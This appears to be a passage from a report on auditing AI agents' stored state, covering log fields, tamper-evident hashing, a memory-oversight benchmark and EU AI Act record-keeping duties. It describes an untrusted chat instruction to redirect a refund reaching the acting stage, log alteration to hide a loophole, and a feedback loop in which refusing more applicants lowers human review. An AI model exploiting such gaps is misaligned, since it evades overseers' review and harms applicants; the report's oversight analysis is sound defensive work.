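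A moving average's log has a built-in check for missing updates, since each entry's old value should equal the previous entry's new value. If one entry ends at 0.6175 and the next begins at 0.675, an update is missing, and the difference is what one success would add.

The level of detail in the log also matters. Khatchadourian compared runs of two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Decisions agreed in about 95% and 94% of runs, respectively, and the sequence of tool names agreed in 69% and 67%. When the comparison included the arguments passed to the tools, agreement fell to 52% and 45%. In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order in three runs, so a log of tool names alone would have shown the runs as identical. But the search in one run used a slightly different term and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases.

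### A minimal entry for a state variable

For the refund agent, a small set of fields would be enough:

| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Old value | 0.5500 | Check it against the previous entry |
| New value | 0.6175 | Compare it with the threshold |
| Triggering event | Task 4812, question about opening hours, success | Judge whether it should have counted |
| Version of the update rule | Version 3, a = 0.15 | Recompute the new value |
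| How the value acted | Threshold 0.60, case not sent to staff | See whether it affected the decision |
| Links | Model version and retrieved records | Look for other causes |

A value often changes in one task and affects a decision in a later one, so the scaffold should write the first four fields at each update and the last two at each decision that uses the value. If the value influences the model through the prompt, the entry needs the exact text the model received. Values also need to be logged at full precision. If a confidence of 0.5996 were rounded to 0.60, the log would seem to show that the agent had reached the threshold but still sent the case to staff.

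At 10:02 the agent sends a claim for a large refund to staff, and at 10:20 it approves an identical claim by itself. A log without the fields in the table would show two identical messages, the same model and code versions, and two different outcomes. The difference could be due to chance, a fault in the code, or a change by the provider. Sending the message to fresh copies of the agent wouldn't identify the cause, because they would all start with the same confidence.

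Logging the value at each decision explains the puzzle. Confidence rose from 0.55 at 10:02 to 0.6175 at 10:20, crossing the threshold of 0.60. The investigator can also infer that a task succeeded in between, because (0.6175 − 0.85 × 0.55) / 0.15 = 1, which means a success. But to identify that task, the investigator needs a record of the triggering event, which here was only a question about opening hours.

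Logging the version of the rule can reveal a different fault. Suppose the developers had approved a weight of 0.05. With that weight, the success would have raised confidence only to 0.5725, and staff would have seen the second claim. The agent would have followed its code correctly, and the mistake would have been releasing code with a different weight. Brady's two accounts of the fault in Springdrift are hard to reconcile partly because it is unclear which version of the formulas was running.

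The links help if the value was not the cause. If confidence was above 0.60 both times, the investigator would compare the model versions and the notes the scaffold retrieved for each claim.

To protect privacy, the log should record the triggering event as a reference to the customer's message, not a copy. The operator can then delete the message and keep the chain of values, because recomputing confidence requires only the successes and failures. Replaying the model call, however, requires the full prompt, including any personal details. NovaFabric scans its records for secrets, and in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's test it removed all 14 types of planted credential. But the technical report lists passwords and personal data in general among what the scanner can miss. Legal retention periods may also prevent an operator from deleting such material early.

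Someone may also want to change the log, for example to hide that a known loophole let the refund through. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven commercial and open-source tracing tools and found none that could prove whether anyone had altered a stored record. A common remedy is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one. Changing 0.6175 to 0.55 then breaks the link to the next entry. Rhodes and Kang's prototype, which uses such links, rejected every log in which they had replaced, reordered or deleted entries.

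A person who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute all its hashes, so someone else must hold the signing key or a copy of the latest hash. Even then, the signature or hash proves only that nobody has changed the entry since it was signed or hashed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that whoever holds the key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it. Recomputing each value from the update rule gives some protection, because a false value has to be consistent with all the entries around it.

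### When nobody recorded the source

Research has paid less attention to auditing stored state than to using it. *Always-On Agents*, a survey by Ding and colleagues, sorts 435 works by which stages of handling state they address. Retrieval appears in 269 and writing in 200, but audit appears in only 88 and rollback in 27. None of them reports how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it required. The survey doesn't cover every relevant work, but most of its search rounds looked specifically for subjects such as audit and rollback, so the imbalance is unlikely to result from a failure to search for them.

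The survey also explains why audits fail when the scaffold didn't record each record's sources as it wrote the record. To find the records that led to an action, an auditor needs links from the action to those records and from each record to its own sources. Without those links, an auditor can see only what the store contains now. Suppose the refund agent condenses twelve cases into the note "Claims involving this courier are usually genuine," and one of the twelve later proves fraudulent. If the note has no links, nobody can tell that it is partly based on a fraudulent case, or list the refunds that the agent paid because of the note. A search for similar text might suggest candidates, but it can't establish which cases the agent used.

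Ding and colleagues built a pilot called AOEP-v0 (Always-On Evaluation Protocol) to test whether existing memory systems keep the information that such oversight needs. It feeds a system one event at a time, such as a restart, a deletion request, a withdrawn permission or an instruction from an untrusted source. A program then checks the system's answers to neutral questions. Fifteen checks cover duties such as stating which permissions are in force, pointing out conflicting instructions and logging a rollback. Another 41 check that nothing forbidden has leaked.

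| System | Duties met, out of 15 | Leak checks passed, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program with the rules built in | 15 | 41 |
| All event text in the prompt | 7 | 40 |
| Most recent event text | 7 | 40 |
| Event text retrieved by similarity | 7 | 40 |
| Facts that a model extracted from the events | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0, a memory package that also extracts facts | 3 | 36 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |

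The three systems that stored plain text retrieved it differently but got the same score, so better retrieval would probably not have helped. They could answer questions that a model can settle from the text, such as whether someone had deleted a value, but failed when the answer depended on a record that somebody has to keep up to date. Extracting facts made the results worse because it discarded the details about permissions and sources. The system with no memory passed every leak check because it had nothing to leak, which is why Ding and colleagues score the duties separately.

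One of three longer episodes involved a refund, with an approval policy, an untrusted chat message with an instruction to redirect the money, an outdated retry and a request to delete a payment card. Across the three episodes, the reference program met all nine duties, the plain-text systems met four, and the fact-extracting system met two. The plain-text systems also let the attacker's instruction reach the stage where the agent acts.

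These results partly follow from the design of the test. Ding and colleagues wrote both the duties and the reference program that fulfils them, and the other systems had no fields for much of the information the test required. The models that read the memories had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so a leading model might work out far more from the full text. Ding and colleagues also say they haven't run the most important control, adding the missing fields to a fact-extracting system and repeating the test. None of the episodes included a mood, confidence or load variable, but the same control would be easy to run with such a variable. A tester could store the refund agent's history once as plain text and once with the fields in the minimal entry, then ask several models why the second claim never reached staff.

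## What do laws and standards require to be recorded?

It is good practice for a shop to log the fields that would show why a refund claim never reached staff, but the shop can normally choose whether to do so. The European Union's AI Act requires some record-keeping for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring or assessing creditworthiness, and systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's record-keeping articles don't mention stored variables like mood or confidence, so applying the articles to such variables takes some interpretation.

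### Duties and dates

The Act distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market or into service, from the deployer, which uses it. Before release, the provider has to put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes these duties:

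| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | The provider's instructions must list any changes planned at the time of the assessment and, where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 15 | The system must perform consistently throughout its lifecycle and, if it keeps learning, the provider must limit feedback loops |
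| 18 | The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after release |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same six-month minimum for deployers.

Articles 12 to 26 were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 15, 19 and 26.

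A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If the provider has lawfully released at least one unit by then, further units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

It isn't clear how this exemption applies to an agent whose state drifts. "Design" most naturally means the code, the update rule and the thresholds, not the current value of a variable. On that reading, an agent released in November 2027 could drift for years without being subject to these duties. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". But the Act defines that term by comparison with the initial conformity assessment, which an agent released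 before the deadline may never have had.

### The refund agent moves into lending

Suppose a lender takes over the refund agent and uses it to decide individuals' loan applications. The agent keeps its confidence variable, with a = 0.15, and still sends cases to staff when the value is below 0.60. Annex III covers this use.

The lender now has the provider's duties, even though another company wrote the formula. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The paper belongs to a think-tank series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. The amended Act requires the original provider to supply documentation, information about known failure modes, and technical access, but not if that provider clearly ruled out high-risk use. In that case,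 the lender might be unable to find out how the agent calculates confidence and would have trouble documenting it.

Dividing the work among several agents probably wouldn't remove these duties. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

### Is a change in confidence an event?

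Article 12 doesn't define an event. It gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, which includes the times of each use and the people who verified the result. Other systems must be able to record events that are relevant to any of three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after release
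- helping the deployer monitor its operation

The text therefore requires a change in confidence to be recorded if it is relevant, and deciding which changes are relevant takes interpretation. The clearest case is a change that crosses 0.60, because it determines whether a person reviews the loan. A change that takes the value outside the range the provider assessed also seems relevant, since it may be a sign of a substantial modification.

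It is less clear whether a rise from 0.80 to 0.83 after one success must be recorded. The provider could argue that it doesn't need to log the new value, because anyone with the starting value, the outcomes and the formula can recompute it. This is a fair argument for a moving average, provided that no outcome is missing. It fails for a mood description that a model call rewrites, so logging every update is safer.

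The lender also has to make the logs understandable. A column headed "conf" would be of little use to an overseer who didn't know the formula or the threshold. If the lender supplies the agent to other firms, Article 13 requires its instructions to explain such details where they are relevant to interpreting the logs.

An organisation is required to keep only the logs under its control. The agent's confidence value is stored in the scaffold, so whoever runs the scaffold can keep a history of that value. Records of how a rented model processed a request may be held only by the company that runs the model.

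### Is drift a substantial modification?

According to Schnurr's summary, Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change triggers a new assessment. myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* adds that, for systems that continue to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

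Suppose the lender's documentation contains the update rule, the threshold and test results for confidence values from 0.40 to 0.95. Movement within that range is then foreseen, so it isn't a substantial modification as long as performance also stays within what the lender assessed. The text supports this fairly directly, because the definition in Article 3 excludes foreseen changes, whether or not a moving average counts as learning.

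The condition about performance matters because confidence could be at 0.90, well within the range, while the agent refuses applicants from one region far more often than it did in testing. Schnurr points out that changes from continued learning must stay within the limits of the risk assessment. A provider that declared the whole range from 0 to 1 to avoid the problem would have to show that the agent complies at every value.

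The treatment of a value outside the declared range depends on interpretation. If the stored value is part of the system, a fall to 0.30 is an unforeseen change, and a substantial modification if it affects compliance. If the value is only data the system processes, like the queue of applications, the system hasn't changed. The lender would still have to ensure consistent performance under Article 15.

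There is a good argument for treating the value as part of the system, because a rise in confidence from 0.55 to 0.65 has the same effect on the next application as lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.50. Schnurr lists changes to safety thresholds and human oversight among those that may affect compliance. But Schnurr leaves open a similar case, in which a personnel department uses a vendor's settings to change scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. This may shift the system's risks even though nobody has changed its code or training data.

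Under this reading, the reason for a new conformity assessment could also disappear when the lender had barely begun it. If confidence falls to 0.30, a single success raises it to 0.405, back inside the declared range. The rule seems better suited to lasting changes, such as a new formula. A practical solution is to plan for brief departures from the range in the initial assessment and send those cases to staff.

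Stored notes are harder to declare in advance because they have no numerical range. The provider would have to set limits on the agent's performance instead, such as a maximum rate of wrong refusals, and keep testing whether the agent stays within them.

Even planned changes to one system can impair another that relies on it. In one of Schnurr's hypothetical cases, a hospital uses a system that estimates the risk of surgery, and its provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. A second system, which uses those estimates to set alarm thresholds for patients after surgery, may then perform worse although nobody has changed it. Drift in the lending agent could similarly affect a fraud-checking system that receives only the cases the agent refers.

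Schnurr proposes clearer guidance, with criteria and examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on this in June 2026.

### Feedback loops in lending

Whether a moving average counts as learning matters for Article 15, which requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That seems broad enough to cover a value that determines who reviews a loan, but the recital concerns modifications and does not settle the meaning of Article 15.

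The lending agent could easily develop such a loop. The lender can see whether approved applicants repay, but not whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose 90% of the approved loans are repaid, and the scaffold counts every refusal as a success unless the applicant complains. If nobody complains and the agent approves half of all applications, its expected signal is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95

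If the agent approves only one application in ten, with the same repayment rate, the expected signal rises to 0.99. Refusing more people raises the agent's confidence, which makes staff less likely to review its decisions.

The article doesn't specify whether "biased" means unfair to a group or consistently wrong in one direction, and the loop could involve either. Random staff checks, like those for the refunds, would be one suitable measure.

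### Is six months long enough?

Articles 19 and 26 require logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, with a minimum of six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. A provider that is a financial institution subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of its documentation under financial services law, so a bank would need to check those rules as well.

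Six months is more than enough for a variable that changes quickly. If the lender handles 50 applications a day and confidence changes after each one, an event from six months ago has almost no effect on the current value.

But a lender may not know for months or years whether a loan will be repaid. Suppose the scaffold instead updates confidence once a month from repayment figures, with the same a = 0.15. After six updates, the share of the old value that remains is

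0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38

If the lender deletes logs after six months, it no longer has records of the events that account for 38% of the weight in the current value. It would have to keep 29 months of updates to bring that share below 1%.

The Act doesn't link the retention period to how long past events affect a variable's value. One could reasonably interpret an "appropriate" period for this agent as longer than six months, but a regulator might accept a shorter one. The lender could delete old entries and keep the variable's value from just before the first remaining entry as a checkpoint. Investigators could then recompute later values, but they couldn't check whether the checkpoint itself was correct.

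Even a fast variable can have effects that outlast the logs. A tool locked when confidence fell may still be locked after the lender has deleted the log entry that recorded the drop. If a borrower complains about an old decision three years after release, the lender must still have the technical documentation, but it may have deleted the confidence value from the day of the decision.

### The Singapore Consensus and draft logging standards

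The Singapore Consensus deals with accumulated state more directly than the Act's record-keeping articles. Its companion report on agents treats auditability as a goal alongside validated deployment and runtime assurance. The Consensus also calls for continuing checks, independent of the agent's self-reports, that its accumulated state still has the properties testers validated. The lender could meet part of this request by recomputing confidence from the log with separate software. However, the Consensus sets research priorities and has no legal force.

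More detailed requirements may come from technical standards. If the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Two logging standards relevant to Article 12 were still drafts in early June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies examine it.

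CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the catalogue entry for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970, gives a publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first duties apply. The standard covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. It is designed for use with a risk management system, so a provider's risk assessment could affect which variables it logs. A provider that recognises that the confidence variable can let loans escape human review has a clear reason to log it, but one that overlooks the variable may not.

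The amended Act also requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring after release, with a voluntary template for the provider's plan, by 2 September 2027. A lender that waits for the guidance will have three months to adapt its logs before the duties begin.
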